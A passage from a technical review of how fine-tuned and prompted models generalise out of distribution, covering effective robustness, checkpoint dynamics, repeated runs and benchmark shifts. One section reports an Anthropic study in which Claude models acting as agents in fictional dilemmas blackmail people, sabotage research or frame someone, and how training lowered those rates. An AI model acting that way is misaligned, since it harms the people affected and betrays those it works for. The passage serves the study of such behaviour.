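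But the best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, and the two had similar OOD scores. In an invented example, a fine-tuned model scores 93 on SQuAD and 70 OOD, and lies on a line with a probit slope of 0.9. At a SQuAD score of 83, this line gives an OOD score of 52. An in-context model that scored 83 on SQuAD and 70 OOD would therefore have an effective robustness of 18 points, but it would do no better than the fine-tuned model on new kinds of text.

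A likely explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model both the task and the conventions of one dataset. Suppose a zero-shot model answers 80 of 100 SQuAD questions with skills that work on any passage. A fine-tuned model with the same score might answer only 65 with such skills and the other 15 by relying on SQuAD's conventions, such as how long an answer usually is. It could then lose some or all of those 15 points on a dataset with different conventions.

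If so, models with less fine-tuning should lie between the two groups, and some do. Awadalla and colleagues also trained models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples. Those with a new span-prediction layer stayed near the line of the fully fine-tuned models. Those that learned to write out the answer after a prompt, with no new layer, lay above it. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were furthest above, but as their training examples increased from 16 to 1,024, their SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell. That doesn't require their OOD scores to fall. It is enough for them to rise more slowly than the line does. (Changes over the course of a single training run are a separate matter.)

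The contrast between the two formats suggests that adding a new layer is partly responsible for the lower robustness. A model pre-trained to continue text can use that ability to answer questions, while a new layer has to be trained from scratch on SQuAD. However, the two GPT models were larger than the other few-shot models, so their size or architecture may explain some of their advantage.

SearchQA is an exception to this pattern. Most zero-shot and in-context models had no additional robustness on it, and only GPT-J and OPT-175B still did better than the rest. Shortened passages may have contributed to this. For in-context learning, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens, which is enough for most SQuAD passages, but the average SearchQA passage has over 600 words, so the answer must often have been missing from the model's input. They mention no such cut for zero-shot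 models, so it explains at most part of the result.

### The large models of 2023 on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues compared their fine-tuned T5 and DeBERTa models with prompted large models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The table shows the results for text-davinci-003 when its prompt included examples from the ID set. Each OOD figure is an average over three datasets.

| Task | Fine-tuned small model, ID | text-davinci-003, ID | Fine-tuned small model, OOD | text-davinci-003, OOD |
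|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity detection | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The small models score higher on every ID set, and the large model scores higher OOD on four of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are better for ID data and large models with in-context learning are better for OOD data. The OOD conclusion has weaker support when the datasets are considered individually. With in-context examples, text-davinci-003 beat the small models on nine of the 15 OOD sets, gpt-3.5-turbo on seven and LLaMA-7B on three.

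BOSS favours the prompted models because its test sets were chosen partly for being hard for a fine-tuned T5 and DeBERTa. A different type of model has different weaknesses, so it will tend to compare better with fine-tuned models on these sets than on a neutral selection.

It is also hard to say how much of the advantage comes from prompting, because the two OpenAI models differ from T5 in size, pre-training data and later training, and Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune them. In a comparison of models closer in size, T5-3B fine-tuned on the full ID sets beat LLaMA-7B with in-context examples on 12 of the 15 OOD sets. T5-3B could not use in-context examples at all. So the large models' OOD scores are better evidence for the value of what they learned before the task than for leaving their weights unchanged.

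### When "in-distribution" means different things

Effective robustness compares models at equal ID scores, which assumes that the ID set is equally close to every model's training data. SQuAD is closer to the training data of a model fine-tuned on it than to that of a zero-shot model, so the assumption does not hold when comparing the two.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ID test can change which image models look more robust. It compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on captioned images from a collection called YFCC. The OOD test was the newer ImageNet test set from 2019. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models generally lay above the ImageNet models and seemed more robust. With accuracy on held-out YFCC images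 on that axis instead, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models. Each group looked more robust when the ID test came from the other group's training distribution, because unfamiliar data lowered its ID score and therefore the OOD score that the line predicted for it.

Their repair is to use both ID tests at once. Instead of a line, they fit a plane:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on ID set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on ID set 2) + b

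The two weights and b come from the fit, and effective robustness is calculated using the plane's prediction instead of the line's. The researchers also trained models on mixtures of the two sources to get enough different combinations of the two ID scores.

The correction removed most of the apparent differences. In a comparison of ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, the LAION models' average effective robustness fell from +6.0 points to zero. On ImageNet-R, one of the four OOD sets, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98. Adding a variable always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, so results on other models are more convincing. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used in the fit, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. On ImageNet-R, however, these models remained 7.5 points above the plane.

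The objection applies to the question-answering testbed, where SQuAD was the only ID set. If zero-shot models are unfamiliar with SQuAD, that would explain at least part of how far they sit above the line. The fall in effective robustness between 16 and 1,024 examples is also consistent with this explanation, since models become more familiar with SQuAD with every example.

In-context examples don't seem to make a model familiar with a dataset in the same way. On ten of the BOSS OOD sets, Yuan and colleagues replaced the ID examples in text-davinci-003's prompt with examples from the OOD set's own training data. Scores changed by −3.7 to +1.4 points and fell on most sets. If four or five tweets in the prompt don't give the model an advantage on tweets, a few Amazon reviews probably don't give it an advantage on Amazon reviews either.

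The objection doesn't explain why few-shot models with a new span-prediction layer followed a different trend from those without one, since both kinds were trained on SQuAD examples. The format or the choice of pre-trained model must be responsible.

The repair would be difficult to apply to language models. It requires a test set that matches each model's training data, which Shi and colleagues point out is impossible when that data is private. They also assume that the ID sets are closer to each other than to the OOD sets, which is hard to check for a corpus that covers much of the web. They leave language data to future work.

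Even a successful repair would answer a narrower question than many readers have. If broad pre-training raises a model's scores on the second ID set and the OOD set together, the model does not count as more robust, because its OOD score is no higher than the plane predicts. That is the right result for someone asking whether a training method does more than its data would predict, but it is little help to someone choosing a model for unfamiliar text.

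### Fine-tuned and prompted models since 2023

A comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning is fairer when both use the same models and examples. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) did this with OPT models, using RTE as the ID set and HANS as the OOD set. With 16 examples, a fine-tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model did about as well as a 30-billion-parameter model with in-context learning, and fine-tuning improved further with larger models and more data. This contradicts the view that in-context learning inherently generalises better. The result conflicts less with the 2022 testbed than it seems to, because the researchers fine-tuned the models with a prompt-like pattern, the format that kept few-shot models above the line in that testbed.

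Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided contamination by using artificial languages. They wrote grammars that generate strings of tokens and used 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models learned from up to 1,024 strings, supplied either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. The researchers then tested whether a model gave new valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones, such as valid strings with a few random edits. For the OOD test, the valid strings came from a different language.

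On languages made of meaningless strings, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in distribution, though some models' in-context results came close, and the two methods did equally well OOD. Neither generalised beyond languages close to the one in training. By the usual measure, in-context learning would have the higher effective robustness here, again without a higher OOD score. On MNLI, the same researchers found that fine-tuning did better OOD. They attribute the disagreement to natural-language benchmarks, which have vague boundaries and may be in the pre-training data. The disagreement could also mean that results on meaningless strings don't carry over to tasks where models have relevant knowledge.

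Ghosh and colleagues also object that the 2022 testbed fine-tuned models for only two to five epochs. Longer training could matter, as it did for BERT on HANS. But the adapters and similar methods in that testbed were trained for 10 or 15 epochs, using the checkpoint with the best validation score, and they were no more robust than fully fine-tuned models. So too little fine-tuning is unlikely to be the main reason fine-tuned models lay below prompted ones.

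On in-distribution data, fine-tuned models still beat prompted ones on some tasks. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found that fine-tuned BERT-family models were competitive with prompted large models and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but most did worse on genre and topic. Genre and topic labels depend on dataset-specific guidelines, which a fine-tuned model can learn from examples.

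*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent comparison that includes a change of dataset. It uses ten social-media datasets in five languages, labelled for joy, sadness, anger and fear. Two multilingual BERT-type encoders were fine-tuned separately on each dataset, then tested on that dataset and on the others. The paper compares them with zero-shot systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and several "decision models", which return a probability for each answer on a fixed list. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions.

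The three best zero-shot systems, including GPT-6 Luna, scored about one point below an encoder fine-tuned on the target dataset. The test sets were too small to rule out a gap of four or five points, and on individual datasets either approach could win by as much as 22 points. The zero-shot systems scored 8 to 15 points higher than encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset. In 2023, text-davinci-003 trailed the small fine-tuned models by at least six points on every BOSS ID set. On this task, the best prompted systems have nearly closed the ID gap while keeping a clear lead OOD.

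That lead probably overstates how much fine-tuning on the wrong data hurts performance. Each encoder's OOD score is an average over every other source dataset, including small ones and ones in another language, whereas a sensible developer would pick the closest match. The datasets are also public, so the large models may have already seen some of the test posts. *Toward Robust In-Context Learning* (Xu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that large models' advantage on OOD tasks tends to shrink as the shift becomes more severe, so a lead on social-media posts may not extend to more unusual text.

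Piccolo and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-6 Luna, so their comparison, like the one on BOSS, changes both the model and the adaptation method. It supports using a strong prompted model when there are no labelled data from the target source. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning GPT-6 Luna on another dataset would raise or lower its score on the target.

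## What happens within one fine-tuning run and between repeated runs

Most ID-OOD plots compare finished models. A developer who fine-tunes a single model instead has a series of checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Even where finished models lie on a rising line, the checkpoints from one run may not follow it, and a second run with the same data and settings can end at a different point on the plot.

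### Effective robustness fades in image models

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied this in image classifiers, which fall unusually close to their baseline lines. They fine-tuned networks pre-trained on a large image collection on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and scored them after every epoch. In the middle of fine-tuning, the pre-trained networks were well above the line for ordinary finished models. Their effective robustness, the height above that line, then shrank, and on the replicated CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets it disappeared by the end. Networks that started from random weights stayed near the line throughout.

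ID and OOD accuracy both rose while this happened. That is possible because the line rises too. For CIFAR-10 and its replication, Andreassen and colleagues fitted

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.83 × logit(ID accuracy) − 0.47

which gives an OOD accuracy of 79.5% at 90% ID and 91.8% at 97% ID. Take an invented run in which one checkpoint scores 90% ID and 84% OOD, and the finished model scores 97% and 92%. OOD accuracy rises by eight points, but effective robustness falls from 4.5 points to 0.2. Anyone who stopped this run at its most "robust" checkpoint would have a worse model on both test sets.

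The peak was higher for larger networks and for those pre-trained on more, and more varied, data. Neither the learning rate nor the choice between training the whole network and training only its last layer made much difference. How much effective robustness remained also depended on the shift. At the same ID accuracy, one network had lost all its effective robustness on the replicated ImageNet test but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, two sets of less conventional images.

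Andreassen and colleagues tested whether effective robustness fades because the network forgets what it learned in pre-training. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they kept mixing ImageNet pictures into the training data, it stayed at 63%, but effective robustness still faded. So keeping most of its ImageNet accuracy was not enough to keep the robustness, at least in this small network.

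At its peak, the best network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet pictures that every ordinary model got wrong. By the end of fine-tuning, it was right and wrong on much the same pictures as those models. This agrees with Mania and Sra's account, in which models fall on one line because they fail on the same examples.

### An early peak in OOD accuracy

In some recent language-model runs, OOD accuracy falls during training. Most of the evidence comes from models trained in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers and learns from a reward, for example for reaching the correct result.

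Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, followed Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B through both stages on three tasks, each with a rule that changes between training and the OOD test:

- In a card game, the model must combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test.
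- In a navigation task, the training answers use compass directions and the test answers use left and right.
- In a matrix task, the model learns to compute one property, the rank, and the test is on another, the determinant.

On the card game, Llama's OOD accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and Qwen's at checkpoint 120 of 800, while ID accuracy kept rising. But on the other two tasks, Qwen's OOD scores peaked at checkpoints 95 and 650, shortly before the researchers switched to RL at checkpoints 100 and 800, respectively.

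An earlier paper from the same group, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reports OOD scores for the card game. Llama's score fell from a peak of 17.5% to 9.0% at the end of supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 15.4% after RL, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Qwen's score fell from 19.7% to 17.1% and then returned to 19.7%.

The test has only 234 items, so Qwen's fall of six items could easily be chance. Llama's fall of 20 items is harder to attribute to chance, but it is measured from the highest of many noisy scores, which makes any later decline look bigger. A separate run on the card game provides stronger evidence. Its OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% (38 items) at the first recorded checkpoint to 4.7% (11 items) at the last, while its ID accuracy rose from 25% to 76%.

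Jin and colleagues also applied RL to Qwen from 16 different supervised checkpoints. Six of them show the pattern:

| Supervised checkpoint | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

RL raised OOD accuracy at all eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100 and lowered it at all the others. Most of the changes are small enough that each could be sampling error, although accuracy fell by more than nine points at checkpoint 1,300. Chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern because the direction of the changes is so consistent. The best OOD accuracy after RL only equalled the best before it.

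Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the reward. RL learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, so it has little to learn from when a model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right.

Comparing supervised fine-tuning with RL at one fixed stopping point can make RL appear to have added an ability that the model already had and lost. This affects how to interpret the popular 2025 claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises and RL generalises. When Jin and colleagues reproduced the comparison behind that claim, the RL models beat the supervised ones on the OOD tests at the end of training, but some earlier supervised checkpoint always did better than the RL model.

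### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

A model overfits when it fits its training examples more and more closely but gets worse on new examples from the same source. This did not happen in the card game, where loss on held-out ID examples kept falling and ID accuracy kept rising. Stopping training when the ID validation score stops improving, the usual safeguard, would therefore have selected a late checkpoint with poor OOD accuracy.

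What the model learns in the card game suggests a reason. To solve an OOD item, it must first read a king as 13, as the prompt tells it to, and then find a valid sum. Fine-tuning improves its arithmetic but also teaches it that a king is always 10. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two steps succeed as follows:

| Stage | Reads the cards correctly | Then finds a valid sum | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
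| Early | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Middle | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Late | 20% | 45% | 9% |

OOD accuracy rises and then falls, although performance on each step of the task changes in only one direction. Jin and colleagues saw signs of this in their runs. After about checkpoint 50, the loss on OOD answers was rising while OOD accuracy was still improving. After looking through the answers, they attributed this to the model misreading more cards while getting better at arithmetic.

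RL may help because many card problems have several valid solutions. RL rewards all of them, while supervised fine-tuning penalises any solution other than the one in the training data.

The researchers also looked for the change in the models' weights. A weight matrix combines a set of directions with a set of strengths, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input along each direction. Restoring the strengths to their values at the OOD peak had almost no effect, because they had hardly changed during fine-tuning. Restoring the directions in Llama's first ten and last five layers recovered OOD accuracy, but restoring directions had much less effect in Qwen. The result locates the change in Llama's weights but doesn't explain why training on one rule causes it.

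### Other tasks and other shapes

The card game is an extreme case, since the OOD rule contradicts the training rule. In a broader test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on Open-R1, a public collection of worked reasoning, and then trained them with RL on mathematics. They measured OOD performance as the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 55.3 to 51.1 after fine-tuning and rose to 54.6 after RL. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 46.4 to 42.0 and then rose to 43.6.

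These runs had no early peak, because the best checkpoint was the model before any fine-tuning. The average score recovered after RL, but results differed widely between benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was 71.4 after RL, higher than the 67.1 it started with. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, its score had dropped from 61.4 to 52.1 before RL and recovered only to 52.3.

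RL without any supervised stage did more harm. After 400 steps, the same model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, fell from 33.9 to 15.2. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably in a form the scorer could not use.

Other studies have found the opposite curve. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and InternLM2.5-20B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one epoch, the models showed the weak OOD generalisation that earlier studies had found. Over eight epochs, scores on several OOD benchmarks fell, then recovered and ended above their starting level. Someone who stopped training at the low point would wrongly conclude that supervised fine-tuning doesn't generalise.

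The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two curves and suggests that different evaluation tasks may explain the conflict. Task differences can't fully explain it, because both studies used IFEval. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen run, the IFEval score fell at every recorded checkpoint, from 54.2 to 39.4. In the eight-epoch runs, it dipped and then rose above its starting level. Those runs began with base models, which have had no training in following instructions and so had less of that skill to lose. The data and the length of training also differed.

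Training data seem to matter a good deal. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain supervised fine-tuning generalises well when the prompts are varied and the answers include worked reasoning. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), vision-language models lost only a little OOD performance when another model from the same family wrote the training answers, and more when the answers came from elsewhere. This is probably because a model has to change less to imitate answers that resemble its own.

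A study of models that operate computers shows that how well a single run appears to generalize can depend on the OOD test set. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B to click on the right element in a screenshot. The training screenshots came from a browser-based copy of Windows 11, and the OOD tests used screenshots of real software.

| Test | Items | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning |
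|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 copy (ID) | 2,000 | 70.0 | 82.1 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, professional desktop programs | 1,530 | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| OSWorld-G, general operating-system tasks | 510 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| ScreenSpot-V2, a mix of mobile, web and desktop | 1,272 | 83.0 | 85.9 |
| Average of the three OOD tests | | 60.9 | 60.8 |

Over 1,000 steps, the ID score rose by 12 points. ScreenSpot-Pro fell to 45.8 at step 500 and had recovered only to 47.1 by step 1,000. The table's figure is slightly higher because it comes from the checkpoint with the best OOD average. The gain on OSWorld-G is about eight items and could be due to chance. Fine-tuning would appear to damage the model if judged by ScreenSpot-Pro alone, to improve it modestly if judged by ScreenSpot-V2 alone, and to have no effect if judged by the average.

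As in the vision-language study, fine-tuning did less damage when the training answers came from a source similar to the model itself. In one variant, the model learned from an averaged copy of itself. The copy received a hint about the target, and the researchers discarded its wrong clicks. The ScreenSpot-Pro score then ended at 53.5, but the ID score rose only to 76.8.

Li Chen and colleagues also started RL from two points in the supervised run. The OOD average reached 64.3 when RL started from step 100 and 63.1 when it started from step 900. Both averages are higher than those of the original model and every checkpoint of the supervised run. RL therefore did more here than repair earlier damage, which limits how far the result from the card game extends. ID accuracy was lower with the earlier start (77.2 against 80.8), so a developer who looked only at the ID score would have chosen the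 later one.

### One hundred runs of the same recipe

When Li Chen and colleagues repeated their best RL run with three random seeds, scores on the tests they compared differed by less than one point. However, all three runs started from the same supervised checkpoint, and other training recipes are much less repeatable.

The best-known example is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classification layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and on average two models gave the same answer to 93% of the examples.

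On HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts, the runs differed most on examples where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise into something that doesn't follow. Accuracy on these examples ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. In the simplest subgroup, where the model must classify "The doctor visited the lawyer" as not entailing "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

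On a scatter plot, these 100 models would form an almost vertical stripe, about one point wide and fifty points tall. The ID score is almost useless for predicting where in the stripe a model lies. Theories that predict a straight line don't really cover this case, so it isn't much evidence against them. Mania and Sra's bound, for instance, assumes that the examples separating two models don't become much more common under the shift. But MNLI contains very few non-entailment pairs with complete word overlap, while rearrangements of this kind make up a sixth of HANS.

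Most of this variation is not visible in the overall HANS score. Accuracy was fairly stable in the other five categories, so a range of 50 points in one category moves the overall score by only about eight. That is still close to the improvement on HANS that Tu and colleagues reported for BERT-base after longer fine-tuning. Researchers therefore need several runs per model before they can attribute a difference of that size to the model or the method.

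McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Later evidence supports their view that runs reach different solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that handled word order and the runs that relied on overlap lay in separate basins. Two models are in the same basin if the weights of one can be gradually changed into those of the other without the loss rising much along the way.

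When training stopped may also have added to the spread between runs. McCoy and colleagues stopped after three epochs. Judging by Tu and colleagues' longer runs, HANS accuracy was probably still climbing then, perhaps at different speeds in different runs. Longer training might narrow the range, though the separate basins suggest that it wouldn't eliminate it.

### Partial correlations between OOD sets

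If ID accuracy doesn't distinguish these models, a developer might add one OOD test and keep the checkpoint that does best on it. That works only if checkpoints that do unusually well on one shift also do so on others.

Boglioni and colleagues tested this with *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two quantities move together after one removes the influence of a third. Here the third quantity is the ID score. OOD scores tend to rise together during training simply because the model is getting better at the task, and an ordinary correlation would mostly pick that up. The calculation has three steps:

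1. Score every checkpoint of a run on the ID set and on each OOD set, leaving out the first two, when training is unstable.
2. For each OOD set, fit a smooth curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, and take the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one.
3. Compute the ordinary correlation between the residuals on one OOD set and the residuals on another.

The residual is effective robustness with the run's own checkpoints as the baseline. A partial correlation near 1 between HANS and PAWS would mean that checkpoints that do better on HANS than their in-distribution performance predicts also do better than predicted on PAWS. A correlation near −1 would mean that those checkpoints do worse than predicted on PAWS.

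The models were OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters), OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion) and the newer SmolLM (3 billion). The researchers used LoRA to train each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. They repeated each run three times and tested on seven other NLI datasets. They removed all neutral examples, so random guessing scores 50%.

The finished models already show how little one OOD score guarantees. After training on SNLI, OPT-30B scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, but 49.7% on PAWS, no better than a coin toss. The partial correlations are no more consistent. These are three of the 21 pairs, for models trained on 128 MNLI examples:

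| Model | RTE and ANLI | HANS and PAWS | SNLI and HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.35 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.21 | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| OPT 13B | 0.56 | 0.39 | −0.38 |
| OPT 30B | 0.03 | 0.60 | −0.45 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.95 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.62 | −0.49 | 0.78 |

HANS and PAWS agree for OPT and SmolLM but not for two of the three OLMo2 models, although both test sets target word overlap and should be the pair most likely to agree. The correlation between SNLI and HANS is negative for every OPT model and positive for all the others. This pattern disappears when the models train on SNLI instead of MNLI, and MNLI becomes a test set. SmolLM's correlation between MNLI and HANS is then −0.54. Boglioni and colleagues describe SmolLM's generalisation as more stable than that of the older OPT. All 21 of SmolLM's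 correlations are positive after training on MNLI, but nine are negative after training on SNLI.

Some of the most striking correlations are not very reliable. The −0.95 for OLMo2 13B comes from a model that reached only 61% on MNLI, 54% on RTE and 51% on ANLI. It had barely learned the task, so the correlation reflects small fluctuations near chance level. If the two datasets have different shares of entailments, these fluctuations could come from changes in how often the model answers "yes".

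Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so two scores that drift slowly over a run can correlate strongly by chance. With three runs per model, some of the variation in these correlations is probably noise. Someone who chooses a checkpoint by one OOD test still has only this noisy relationship to rely on.

The study covers only one task, because few others have as many comparable test sets. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA on at most 128 examples, and full fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples could give steadier correlations. The researchers also could not determine whether the models' pre-training data included the test sets.

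### Training on cases like the test

Developers of current models face the same problem when they train for good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, Claude acts as an autonomous agent with a goal and can pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The score is the share of cases in which it does so, and lower is better.

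The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They generated about 10,000 examples in which the assistant refused the unethical option and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them, but the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

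A second dataset had little in common with the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the dilemma test as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and better on an older version of the audits.

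Like the BERT runs on MNLI, the two models scored about the same on the dilemmas but differed elsewhere, though here the likely cause is the training data rather than chance. The dilemmas had become an ID test for the first model, so its low rate mainly showed that it had learned that kind of scenario. The second model's low rate was better evidence of how it would behave in other situations, because the dilemmas were still OOD for it.

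Kutasov and colleagues see a similar contrast between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment on Sonnet 4.

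Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. In runs on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later RL.

Training on prompts unlike the test was not enough, though. The researchers also had Claude rewrite every response in the advice dataset to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour on the dilemmas was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the prompts were just as different from the test.

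## When better ID scores go with worse OOD scores

On one of the 15 BOSS shifts, OOD accuracy falls throughout as ID accuracy rises, without the recovery seen in the V-shaped NLI plots. Models that detect toxicity better in Civil Comments do worse on AdvCivil, which contains comments from the same source after an automated attack has added typos and distracting sentences. The points form two separate lines, and both slope downwards.

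### The exception in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues suggest that some models score higher on Civil Comments partly because they rely more on spurious correlations. The attack keeps a comment's meaning but removes these correlations, so the models that depend on them most would lose the most accuracy.

They don't test this explanation by measuring how much any model relies on such a feature. It's also unclear whether the features removed by the attack are spurious. A typo in an insult hides the word that makes the comment toxic, and that word is real evidence of toxicity. The explanation also doesn't account for why there are two lines instead of one.

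The mix of labels could account for much of the decline. The scores of prompted models suggest that about 90% of the Civil Comments test set is benign and about 80% of AdvCivil is toxic. If so, a model that always answered "toxic" would score about 11% on Civil Comments and 81% on AdvCivil, and one that always answered "benign" would score about 89% and 19%. Models that mixed the two answers at random would again fall on a straight line, with a slope of −0.78. The scores in the published plot cover almost exactly this range.

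The larger T5-3B, which is not in the plot, started close to this line. Fine-tuning on five examples raised its Civil Comments score from 21.0% to 66.1% and lowered its AdvCivil score from 75.9% to 43.0%. But once it had learned the task from the full dataset, both scores were higher than after five examples, at 86.3% on Civil Comments and 60.8% on AdvCivil.

There is also a much steeper decline among models fine-tuned on all the data:

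| Model | Civil Comments (ID) | AdvCivil (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 with FreeLB | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| T5-3B | 86.3 | 60.8 |
| T5 with label smoothing | 86.7 | 57.8 |
| T5 with focal loss | 87.1 | 57.7 |
| T5, plain fine-tuning | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| T5, plain fine-tuning, as reported in a second comparison | 88.6 | 50.7 |

Three more points on Civil Comments go with 13 fewer on AdvCivil. AdvCivil is so small that neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be sampling error. (A model trained with the ensemble method doesn't fit the pattern, since it scored lower than plain fine-tuning on both sets.)

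The difference in label shares could also produce this decline. Suppose a model correctly classifies 87% of benign comments and 75% of toxic ones in Civil Comments, and 70% and 62% in AdvCivil. With the label shares above, it scores 85.8% on Civil Comments and 63.6% on AdvCivil. Now suppose it labels fewer comments toxic, so that it correctly classifies 91% of benign comments and 71% of toxic ones in Civil Comments, and 86% and 46% in AdvCivil. Its scores are then 89.0% and 54.0%. Its average accuracy over the two labels is still 81% on Civil Comments and 66% on AdvCivil, so it is no better or worse at telling toxic comments from benign ones.

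Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by scoring each model on the altered comments and on their originals, separately for each label. If Yuan and colleagues are right, accuracy on toxic comments should fall only for the altered versions. If models are just becoming less likely to answer "toxic", accuracy on toxic comments should fall for the originals too, and accuracy on benign comments should rise.

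### Declines that model selection hides

AdvCivil was made by an attack, but better ID scores can also go with worse OOD scores on ordinary data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied Camelyon17, an image task of finding tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. They took ten copies of the same image network, pre-trained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs of training, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose across models trained for different numbers of epochs, although their ID accuracies differed very little.

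To cover a wider range of accuracies, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in groups of 24 and penalised them for relying on the same features:

loss = classification loss + 10 × similarity between the layers

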